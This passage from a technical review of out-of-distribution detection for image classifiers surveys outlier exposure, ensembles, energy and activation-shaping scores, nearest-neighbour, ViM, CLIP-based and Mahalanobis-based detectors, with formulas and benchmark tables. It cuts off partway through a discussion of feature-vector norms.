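Other recent work applies the outliers to the features. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a network together with two flat subspaces of its feature space, one fitted to ID images and one to outliers. For features $z$, after centring and scaling, and a subspace with perpendicular unit directions $U$, the reconstruction error is

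$$E(z; U) = \lVert z - UU^\top z \rVert^2.$$

The score is the error in the outlier subspace minus the error in the ID subspace. The paper reports better detection than recent competitors on several benchmarks. It acknowledges that the outlier subspace describes only the outliers available in training.

### An explicit "other" class

Outliers can also form an extra class, so that the classifier chooses among cat, dog and "anything else". Hendrycks and colleagues found this less effective than training the classifier to give outliers equal probabilities for all classes, but in Wan and colleagues' table the two approaches perform about equally well.

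Li and colleagues tested how far such a class generalises. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other", and then tried the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The experiment shows that detection depends on similarity to the training outliers, but because it used only two outlier classes, it doesn't show how strong that dependence is when the outliers are varied.

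In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) obtained a far better result with 1,600 varied outliers. The classifier labelled photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The outliers came from ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from outside ImageNet's standard classes, and the tests used images of cars, textures and flowers.

| Method | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
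|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| "Other" class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The comparison between the last two rows is uneven. Shah trained the classifier with the "other" class from a network pretrained on ImageNet, but for Outlier Exposure only fine-tuned the already trained leaf classifier at a much lower learning rate. The task also favors adding a class, because apple leaves look alike and almost any other photograph looks different. None of the test sets contains an apple leaf with an unknown disease, which is the case a grower would worry about and the one least like the training outliers.

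Synthetic outliers have improved since 2018. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace some objects in street photographs with unfamiliar ones. An object detector, which locates objects as well as classifying them, learns the unfamiliar objects as an additional class and can then apply that class to real unknown objects.

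### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble changes training without using outliers. Several copies of the same network are trained from different random starting weights, and their predicted probabilities are averaged. The copies' predictions should agree on familiar images and may differ on others.

Entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, separates disagreement between networks from uncertainty within each network. If two networks each give a blurry image 50% for cat and 50% for dog, their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each network's own prediction. If one network gives 99% to cat and the other 99% to dog, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits come from the disagreement between the networks, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty.

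Ren and colleagues found that averaging more classifiers improved detection. With clothing as ID and digits as OOD, the AUROC was 73.4% for one classifier, 83.9% for five and 85.7% for twenty. For the bacteria, it rose from 63.4% with one to 69.5% with twenty. Most of the gain comes from the first few networks, though every network adds computation. Ensembles helped density models less. Choi, Jang and Alemi had proposed subtracting the variance of several models' log-likelihoods from their average, but this method's AUROC was only 22.1% in Ren and colleagues' test on clothing and digits.

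Li and colleagues, who argue more generally that a classifier's confidence and features do not measure whether an input comes from another source, also object to using epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which weights are right, so it shrinks towards zero as ID data accumulate, even though the world still contains as many unknown objects. They tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, treating only the weights of its final layer as uncertain. More training data made detection worse, until it was close to that of a single ordinary network. Because the features were fixed, the experiment does not show how fast disagreement would fade between networks that had each learned their own.

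## Since 2020: scores from logits, activations, neighbours and class names

Density models, training with outliers and ensembles all require training beyond the original classifier. Around 2020, researchers returned to scores that need only one trained network. They began with the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards.

### The maximum logit and the energy score

The maximum logit score is simply the largest raw class score:

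$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_c z_c.$$

The energy score combines the logits of all classes:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

The name comes from physics, where energy would be the negative of this quantity. With the sign used here, a higher score means more in-distribution. Three sets of logits show how the scores differ from MSP.

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
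|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.9999 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 2, −8, −8 | 0.9999 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 10.7 |

The first two rows have the same gaps between logits, so MSP can't distinguish them, while the other two scores differ by 8. The reason is that

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = S_{\text{logit}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x),$$

and adding a constant to every logit raises both terms on the right equally. The energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most $\log K$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes, and the two are almost equal when one class dominates.

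*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit for cases like the third row. ImageNet contains many classes that look alike, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. If a classifier splits its probability evenly between two terrier breeds, MSP falls to 50% and an ordinary photograph of a dog looks out-of-distribution, but the maximum logit stays at 10.

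The benefit should therefore grow with the number of similar classes, and it did in their tests. Switching from MSP to the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 90.1% to 90.2% on CIFAR-10, from 85.2% to 87.2% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and from 76.0% to 85.8% for one trained on Places365 scenes. There were exceptions, such as one kind of random noise on which the ImageNet classifier's AUROC fell from 89% to 79%.

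The maximum logit also works for classifiers that can give an image several labels, such as "person", "dog" and "car". These classifiers compute a separate yes-or-no probability for each label, so they have no softmax for MSP to use. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 90.3%, and applying a softmax anyway lowered the AUROC by 19.6%.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score. In one example, a classifier gave a CIFAR-10 test image a top probability of 1.00 and an image of a house number 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.2 and 7.1. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using the energy score instead of the top probability lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on the texture and house-number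 datasets. On CIFAR-100, the energy score lowered the FPR95 from 80.4% to 73.6%, still well above the Mahalanobis score's 54.0%.

ODIN's high temperature doesn't help the energy score. With temperature $T$, the score is $T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$, which for large $T$ is approximately $T \log K$ plus the average logit. The ranking then depends on the average logit, which is a poor score, with an AUROC of 55.5% in the MS-COCO experiment. Liu and colleagues found that raising $T$ towards 1,000 made detection worse, so they left it at 1 and had nothing to tune.

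### When the level of the logits misleads

Liu and colleagues justify the score by the way classifiers learn. The training loss for an image with label $y$ is

$$-z_y + \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k},$$

and reducing it tends to raise the logit of the correct class, so training images should end up with high scores. They also describe the energy as aligned with the probability density of the images.

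The loss does not guarantee either of these things. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes $-z_y$ and the second term by opposite amounts, so the loss stays the same, even if that number differs from image to image. Two classifiers could therefore give identical probabilities for every image and still have energy scores that rank the images in opposite orders. Whether the level of the logits carries useful information depends on the particular trained network and has to be checked.

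The energy score also doesn't fix the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from their training data, because the score grows with the largest logit. Conversely, a blurred or dim photograph of a known class can produce weak features and low logits, so the detector may flag an image that the classifier labels correctly.

Further training can set the level of the scores directly. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier with a penalty on training images that score too low and on outliers that score too high. This gave an average FPR95 of 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and 47.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 8.5% and 58.1% for Outlier Exposure using the same outliers. Like Outlier Exposure, the method needs a collection of outliers for training.

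### ReAct: clipping the largest activations

Another way to improve the energy score is to edit the individual features, called activations, before the final layer turns them into logits. In a ResNet-50, activations are never negative because they have passed through ReLUs.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, plotted the average value of each of the 2,048 activations. For ImageNet images, the averages were nearly the same across the whole vector. For OOD photographs of plants, they varied widely, and some were very high. A few outsized activations can be enough to produce a large logit. ReAct therefore replaces every activation above a limit $c$ with $c$:

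$$\bar h_j = \min(h_j, c).$$

The final layer computes logits from the clipped features, and the detector applies the energy score to them. For the ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues set $c$ to 1.0, which 90% of activations on ID images fall below. They chose this percentage using random-noise images in place of OOD data.

With clipping at the 90th percentile, ReAct lowered the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets from 58.4% to 31.4%. The FPR95 was 44.6% with clipping at the 99th percentile and 74.6% at the 65th, which is worse than without clipping. Clipping at the 90th percentile also reduced classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this by taking the label from the unclipped features. On CIFAR-10, ReAct lowered the FPR95 only from 35.6% to 32.9%.

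Sun and colleagues traced part of the problem to batch normalisation, a step inside many networks that rescales internal values by their mean and variance. A deployed network keeps using the means and variances of its training data, which don't fit OOD images. When they recomputed these statistics on a batch of OOD images, the unusually high activations disappeared and the AUROC on the plant photographs was 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct and 90.0% for the plain energy score. A deployed system can't do this, because it would need a batch of images already known to be OOD. Networks with two other kinds of normalisation showed a similar pattern, so batch normalisation is not the only cause. ReAct lowered the FPR95 of those networks by 14.7 and 23.5 percentage points.

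### ASH and SCALE

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did almost the reverse. Their method, ASH, deletes an image's smallest activations and enlarges the rest. In the main variant, the detector sets up to 90% of the activations to zero and multiplies the others by $e^r$, where

$$r = \frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of the activations kept}}.$$

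Unlike ReAct, ASH needs no statistics from the training data, because it computes the cut-off separately for each image. On the same ImageNet test it reached an FPR95 of 22.8%. Djurisic and colleagues could not explain why it worked and invited others to find an explanation.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, concluded that ASH works because it enlarges the activations it keeps, and that deleting the others hurts detection. In an OOD image, a few activations make up most of the total. The total is spread more evenly in an ID image, so the activations that ASH keeps are a smaller share of it, and $r$ is larger. Their method, SCALE, uses the same $r$ but multiplies every activation by $e^r$ and deletes none.

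To illustrate these edits, suppose four activations feed one logit, each with a weight of 1. An ID image has activations of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, and an OOD image has 3.2, 0, 0 and 0. ReAct clips at 1, and the other methods treat only the largest activation as the part to keep.

| Edit | Logit, ID image | Logit, OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| ReAct | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Deletion only | 0.9 | 3.2 |
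| ASH | 31.5 | 8.7 |
| SCALE | 112.0 | 8.7 |

The ratio $r$ is 3.2/0.9, or about 3.6, for the ID image and 1 for the OOD image. Deletion alone puts the images in the wrong order, but the enlargement corrects it.

Deletion can help in practice. Djurisic and colleagues found that removing the smallest 60% of activations, without enlarging the rest, lowered the FPR95 of the energy score from 58.4% to 50.3%. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, however, deletion alone steadily reduced AUROC. Their derivation assumes that activations follow a Gaussian with its negative values set to zero and that ID activations are higher relative to their spread than OOD activations. These assumptions may not hold for every dataset.

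SCALE multiplies all activations by the same positive number, so only the small offsets $b_c$ can change the order of the classes, and accuracy drops little or not at all. Xu and colleagues also used $r$ in training to give more weight to images with strong ID characteristics.

How well these methods work depends heavily on the network. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, compared published detectors on the OpenOOD benchmark. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SCALE had the best far-OOD AUROC, 96.5%, and ASH had 95.7%. On two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, ASH had AUROCs of 51.6% and 44.6%, no better than guessing. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ASH had a far-OOD AUROC of 78.5%, compared with 90.7% for MSP.

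Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that Xu and colleagues' assumption that ID activations are higher may not hold for transformers. A vision transformer's features can also be negative, because no ReLU precedes the final layer. When they are, a ratio of sums doesn't measure how evenly the activations are spread.

Activation editing misses some kinds of image even on networks that suit it. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that its version of the method did poorly on textures until it was combined with a distance between features. The combination's FPR95 was 4.91 percentage points lower than SCALE's.

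### Distance to the nearest training features

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. This assumption can fail if, for example, the dog class consists of close-ups of faces and photographs of whole animals. The class mean may then lie between two clusters, where there are no training images, yet features at the mean get the best possible score.

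In 2022 Yiyou Sun, Yifei Ming, Xiaojin Zhu and Yixuan Li proposed a detector that avoids any assumption about the shape of the classes. It stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among them. The method first divides every feature vector by its length, giving $u = h/\lVert h \rVert_2$, and the score is

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert u(x) - u_{(k)} \rVert_2,$$

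where $u_{(k)}$ belongs to the $k$-th closest training image. With $k = 1$, a single mislabelled or strange training image could make an OOD image look familiar. A larger $k$ requires a whole neighbourhood of similar images.

The nearest-neighbour score divides each feature vector by its length, so it compares only the pattern of the network's response, not its overall strength. The energy score depends largely on that strength.

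The main drawback is the memory and computation required. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and storing 2,048 features for each as 32-bit numbers takes 10.5 gigabytes. Comparing one new image with all of them takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, more than half of what a ResNet-50 needs to classify the image. Using an approximate search index or a sample of the training images reduces these requirements. As Yahiaoui and colleagues note, the operator still has to update the stored collection whenever the reference data change.

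### ViM: adding a virtual logit

Also in 2022, Haoqi Wang and colleagues combined logits and features in ViM (virtual-logit matching). They started from the observation that training features vary mostly within a limited set of directions, the main subspace. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found that much of the signal for detecting far-OOD images lies outside the high-variance directions, but the logits may hardly depend on those other directions.

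ViM first shifts the features by a fixed vector $o$, chosen so that the final layer needs no offsets. It then splits $h - o$ into a part inside the main subspace and a remainder, the residual $\rho(x)$. The length of the residual, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, becomes the logit of an extra class:

$$v(x) = \alpha \lVert \rho(x) \rVert_2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_c z_c(x_i)}{\sum_i \lVert \rho(x_i) \rVert_2}.$$

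The sums run over training images, and the constant makes the average virtual logit equal to the average maximum logit. ViM then applies a softmax to all $K+1$ logits. The probability of the extra class is its OOD score:

$$p_{\text{virtual}}(x) = \frac{e^{v(x)}}{e^{v(x)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}.$$

Since the sum in the denominator is the exponential of the energy score, ranking images by this probability is the same as ranking them by $v(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$. Suppose two images both have an energy score of 10, so the energy score alone cannot separate them. If their virtual logits are 8 and 12, the extra class gets a probability of 12% for the first and 88% for the second.

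OpenMax and ViM both add an "unknown" class. OpenMax derives that class's logit from unusual patterns among the existing logits, while ViM derives it from features that may have had almost no influence on those logits.

The table compares the approximate storage and computation each method needs for a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, assuming 32-bit numbers and an exact neighbour search. The ViM figures are based on a main subspace of 1,000 dimensions. The last column leaves out the classifier's own computation.

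| Score | What it stores | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | Nothing | Find the largest of 1,000 numbers |
| Energy | Nothing | 1,000 exponentials |
| ReAct with energy | One limit | Run the final layer on clipped features, 2 million multiplications |
| ASH or SCALE with energy | Nothing | Rank 2,048 activations and run the final layer, 2 million multiplications |
| Nearest neighbours | All training features, 10.5 GB | 2.6 billion multiplications |
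| ViM | The main subspace, 8 MB | 2 million multiplications |

### Detectors that need only class names

All of these scores assume a classifier trained on labelled images. An image-text model such as CLIP is instead trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. One network turns an image into a vector, another turns text into a vector of the same length, and training brings each image's vector close to that of its caption. To build a classifier, a user writes the class names into short phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's.

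Maximum concept matching, or MCM, which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns this into an OOD detector. Let $s_c(x)$ be the cosine similarity between the image and the name of class $c$, which is 1 if their vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The score is

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k(x)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. This is MSP with similarities in place of logits. Suppose the names are dog, cat and truck, and $\tau = 1$. A dog photograph with similarities of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15 scores 35.9%. A photograph of an apple with similarities of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.21 scores 33.7%, barely above the minimum of one third.

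Like MSP, the MCM score doesn't change when all the values fed into the softmax fall by the same amount. An image with similarities of 0.10, 0.02 and −0.05 is 0.20 less similar to every class name than the dog photograph is, but it also scores 35.9%.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes using the average gap between the highest similarity and the others, a score called LogitGap:

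$$S_{\text{gap}}(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\max_c s_c(x) - s_k(x)\big).$$

This is the quantity $U_1$ from the analysis of ODIN. The paper reports that ID and OOD images often have similar average logits, but that OOD images have a lower maximum logit and higher logits for the other classes. It also proves that LogitGap detects OOD images better than MCM if MCM's temperature is above $2(K-1)$, which is 1,998 for 1,000 classes. At temperatures that high, MCM ranks images almost entirely by the average gap, so the theorem doesn't imply a large advantage.

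Storing one text vector per class takes only a few megabytes, and the detector needs no in-distribution images. A user can add "apple" to the list of classes, and apples immediately count as in-distribution. Adding a class to an ordinary classifier would require collecting photographs of apples and at least computing new statistics for them.

The class names alone now define what is in-distribution, and they can be ambiguous. ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called "crane", and the word fits both. A near-OOD pickup truck also fits the CIFAR-10 class name "truck", so a detector given only the class names may accept it.

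An object outside the named classes may still be familiar to the model. The pretraining images probably include apples, pickup trucks and most of the other objects used in OOD tests. A good result on such a test means that the detector can tell named classes from unnamed ones, which may be what a user wants, but it is weak evidence about how the detector handles objects that were also absent from pretraining. Conversely, a medical scan might belong to a named class but look unlike anything in the pretraining data.

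The same problem affects ordinary classifiers that start from a large pretrained network. Many were first trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on the standard 1,000. SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's near-OOD test sets, draws its images from ImageNet-21k, so the network can already have learned to recognise classes that the test treats as out-of-distribution.

### How the scores compare on newer networks

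Most of the scores above became known for their results on ResNets. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) tests four of them on transformers, alongside the Mahalanobis variants that are its main subject. It uses ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset and five OOD datasets, including NINCO, a near-OOD set whose creators checked its images for objects from ImageNet's classes. The first three rows of the table show average FPR95, and the rows below show FPR95 for two individual networks.

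| Networks and test | MSP | Maximum logit | Nearest neighbours | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve networks, all five datasets | 52.7% | 53.0% | 40.1% | 38.2% |
| 21 networks, all five datasets | 51.6% | 49.6% | 42.3% | 37.7% |
| 21 networks, NINCO only | 55.8% | 63.5% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| BEiT v2 fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, all five | 38.0% | 25.8% | 35.1% | 29.5% |
| Large DeiT3, all five | 58.1% | 65.9% | 35.9% | 39.7% |

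On average, the scores that use features did much better than those that use only logits. Neither ViM nor nearest neighbours was consistently better, though. ViM beat nearest neighbours on seven of the twelve networks in the first row, but nearest neighbours had the lower average on NINCO.

The maximum logit varied the most. It was the best of the four scores on the BEiT v2 network and the worst on the large DeiT3, and it beat MSP on only five of the twelve networks. This would be expected if ordinary training doesn't constrain the level of the logits, so that the level carries useful information in some networks and little in others. The advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues found on their ResNets in 2019 doesn't extend to classifiers in general. Janiak and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers did not reliably have lower FPR95, so accuracy is not a reliable guide to choosing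 a network either.

### Two scores from 2026

Pasarkar and Dieng treat an image as novel if adding it to the training data makes the data more diverse. They measure diversity with the Vendi score, which is high when the images in a collection differ from one another. Their Vendi Novelty Score (VNS) measures how much adding the image would increase the diversity of a class.

An approximation makes this cheap. For each class, the method keeps only the direction $u_c$ along which the training features are most alike, after dividing every feature vector by its length. It also keeps $\lambda_c$, the average squared cosine between the class's training features and that direction. For a new image with normalised features $u(x)$ and a class with many training images, the growth in diversity is then approximately proportional to

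$$1 - \frac{\big(u_c \cdot u(x)\big)^2}{\lambda_c}.$$

This value is zero if the image fits the class direction as well as an average training image does, and close to 1 if the image is nearly perpendicular to that direction. The detector adds up the values for the most probable classes, giving more weight to more probable ones, and can subtract a similar term for the whole dataset. Although the score was derived from diversity, it is close to a weighted comparison with each class's typical direction.

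Pasarkar and Dieng averaged results over a ResNet-50, a ViT-B/16 and a Swin-T on ImageNet. VNS had an FPR95 of 39.0%, compared with 45.1% for the next best method, a recent variant of the Mahalanobis score. The figure was 53.3% for nearest neighbours, 59.6% for MSP and 69.6% for SCALE. On the ResNet-50 alone, SCALE was better than VNS.

VNS is also fast. Classifying and scoring an image with the ResNet-50 took 0.78 milliseconds with VNS, compared with 0.59 for a score based on logits and 64.7 for the Mahalanobis variant. VNS worked just as well with 1% of the training images. Pasarkar and Dieng tuned its three settings on images of random noise, which they acknowledge may not resemble what a deployed system receives. NINCO remained difficult, with an FPR95 of 47.1%, and VNS accepted 76.1% of the OOD images in SSB-hard.

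Yahiaoui and colleagues proposed Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS), which is closer to nearest neighbours but doesn't keep the individual training images. It divides each class into clusters and forms a box for each cluster from the lowest and highest value of every feature. For a new image, the simplest version counts how many features fall outside each of the predicted class's boxes and uses the lowest count. If a box allows 0.2 to 0.9 for one feature and 0 to 0.5 for another, an image with values of 0.4 and 0.7 has a count of 1 for that box.

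For convolutional networks, BBAS also monitors earlier layers, using the lowest and highest value in each channel and the share of positions where the channel is active. Another version averages the counts over all classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. This helps when the classifier is unsure of the class, and therefore of which set of boxes to use. The next table includes this version and gives AUROCs on ImageNet. Yahiaoui and colleagues had no transformer results for SCALE.

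| Score | Far-OOD, ResNet-50 | Far-OOD, ViT-B/16 | Far-OOD, Swin-T | Near-OOD, ResNet-50 | Near-OOD, ViT-B/16 | Near-OOD, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.2% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 76.8% |
| ASH | 95.7% | 51.6% | 44.6% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 46.5% |
| SCALE | 96.5% | – | – | 81.4% | – | – |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.2% | 90.8% | 89.4% | 71.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% |
| ViM | 92.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 72.1% | 77.0% | 75.2% |
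| BBAS | 95.1% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 78.6% | 82.3% | 83.0% |

BBAS has the best near-OOD results on both transformers, ahead of ViM by 5 and 8 percentage points, while ViM is slightly better on far-OOD images. SCALE leads in both columns on the ResNet-50. Nearest neighbours and ViM are clearly better than MSP at detecting far-OOD images on all three networks, but both do worse than MSP on near-OOD images on the ResNet-50 and the Swin-T.

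## Since 2021: why the Mahalanobis score works for some models and fails for others

The Mahalanobis score, like nearest neighbours and ViM, does better on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 for the near-OOD images. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 74.9%, compared with 80.1% for MSP.

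To find the cause, they split the squared distance into directions, as Kamoi and Kobayashi had done. In the 120 directions where the features vary most, CIFAR-10 images were farther from the class means than CIFAR-100 images were. In the other directions, the two datasets had about the same average distance, but those directions add a large and partly random amount to every image's total, which hides the difference. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found the opposite pattern for house numbers, a far-OOD case, where most of the signal was in the low-variance directions.

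Ren and colleagues reproduced the failure with artificial data. Each point has 1,024 features, and the two classes differ only in the first, where their means are −1 and 1 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The OOD points have a first feature near −3 or 3, eight standard deviations from the closer class mean. That feature alone separates ID from OOD points perfectly, but it adds only about 64 to an OOD point's squared Mahalanobis distance. The other 1,023 features add about 1,023, give or take 45, to every point's squared distance. This variation leaves many ID points with larger distances than some OOD points, and the AUROC was only 83.1%.

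### The relative Mahalanobis score

Their fix subtracts a second distance. Let $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ be the mean and covariance of all training features, ignoring the labels. For class $c$, the relative distance is

$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(h) = (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c) \;-\; (h-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (h-\mu_0),$$

and the score is $-\min_c \mathrm{RMD}_c(h)$. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, this equals $\log p(h \mid c) - \log p_0(h)$ for the best class, where $p_0$ is the single Gaussian fitted to all the features. It is the same idea as the likelihood ratio for density models, with the global Gaussian as the background model.

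If a feature does not differ between classes, the class Gaussian and the global Gaussian are nearly identical along it, so its contributions to the two distances cancel. On the artificial data, the relative score reached an AUROC of 100%. Another way to remove the noise is to keep only the high-variance directions. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, this reached at most 79.7%, slightly below the relative score, and it requires choosing how many directions to keep.

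The cancellation has a drawback. In the earlier example with two features, the class means are $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, and the variances within each class are 4 and 0.25. Across both classes together, the features have mean $(2,0)$ and variances of 8 and 0.25.

| Features | Squared distance to nearest class mean | Squared distance to global mean | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,0)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
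| $(0,2)$ | 16 | 16.5 | −0.5 |
| $(0,20)$ | 1,600 | 1,600.5 | −0.5 |

A lower relative distance means that a point is more in-distribution. The relative score therefore rates $(0,20)$, which is 40 standard deviations from both class means, as more in-distribution than the ordinary point $(2,0)$. This happens because the score discards the second feature, which is the one that shows $(0,20)$ is novel.

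Something similar happens on real networks. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared the two scores on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The relative score lowered the average FPR95 on near-OOD images from 75.5% to 64.6% but raised it on far-OOD images from 32.2% to 61.2%. On the transformers in the same study, the relative score raised far-OOD FPR95 by less than 8 percentage points, if at all.

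The next table gives AUROCs from Ren and colleagues. The vision transformer (ViT) was pretrained on a much larger collection of images. MSP doesn't apply to a network that has not yet been trained on the ID classes, because the network has no softmax probabilities for them.

| Network | ID | OOD | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.0% |
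| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| ViT, pretrained only | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | – | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| ViT, fine-tuned on the ID classes | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| DNA classifier | Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 66.5% | 53.1% | 69.0% |

The relative score clearly outperforms the plain Mahalanobis score in four of the five rows, though on the Wide ResNet it only roughly matches MSP. On the fine-tuned transformer, the plain score is better. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't distinguish classes, which would leave little noise for the relative score to cancel.

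The plain score can also get worse during training, as it did for the DNA classifier. Between steps 50,000 and 500,000, test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The relative score improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

Another fix adjusts the covariance matrix. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that this raised the Mahalanobis score's average AUROC on OpenOOD's near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8% with a ResNet-18, and also helped the relative score.

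### What pretraining changed

In the same month that the relative score appeared, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) showed in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that using a better network could improve detection more than refining the score's formula. The best published AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images was then about 85%. The plain Mahalanobis score reached 96% with a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The researchers also tried the task by eye, picking out images from CIFAR-10's ten classes, and estimated their own AUROC at 96%.

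The pretrained networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 included BiT, a family of ResNets, and MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutions nor a transformer's attention layers.

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| BiT, larger | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
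| ViT-B/16, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |

Accuracy doesn't explain the differences. The larger BiT is slightly more accurate than the ViT-B/16, but its Mahalanobis AUROC is more than five points lower.

The transformers in the last two rows have nearly equal accuracy, but the one pretrained with labels is 4.3 points better with the Mahalanobis score and 7.5 points better with MSP. As with SSB-hard, part of the gain may come from pretraining on labels for the kinds of object that the test treats as OOD. Still, the transformer pretrained without labels also beat the earlier 85%, so labels can't be the whole explanation.

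Fort and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the transformer's features, adding a few known outliers as extra classes. One image from each CIFAR-10 class raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten from each raised it to 99.5%. This method is useful if an operator knows which unfamiliar objects to expect.

### Features with the wrong length

Pretraining did not make the Mahalanobis score reliable. Müller and Hein compared two transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet, a SwinV2-B (87.1% accuracy) and a ViT-B/16 (84.5%). On NINCO, a near-OOD set, the score had an FPR95 of 58.2% with the more accurate SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the ViT.

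They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors, $\lVert h \rVert$, also called the norm. If the features of class $c$ really followed a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$, their squared lengths would average $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$, where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the features' variances. They would also rarely stray far from that average, because for any $\epsilon > 0$

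$$P\Big(\big|\,\lVert h \rVert^2 - \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) - \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2\,\big| \ge \epsilon\Big) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\lVert h \rVert^2)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Samples from a standard Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions have an average length of about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so most of them lie in a thin shell. The idea of typical sets is based on this shell.

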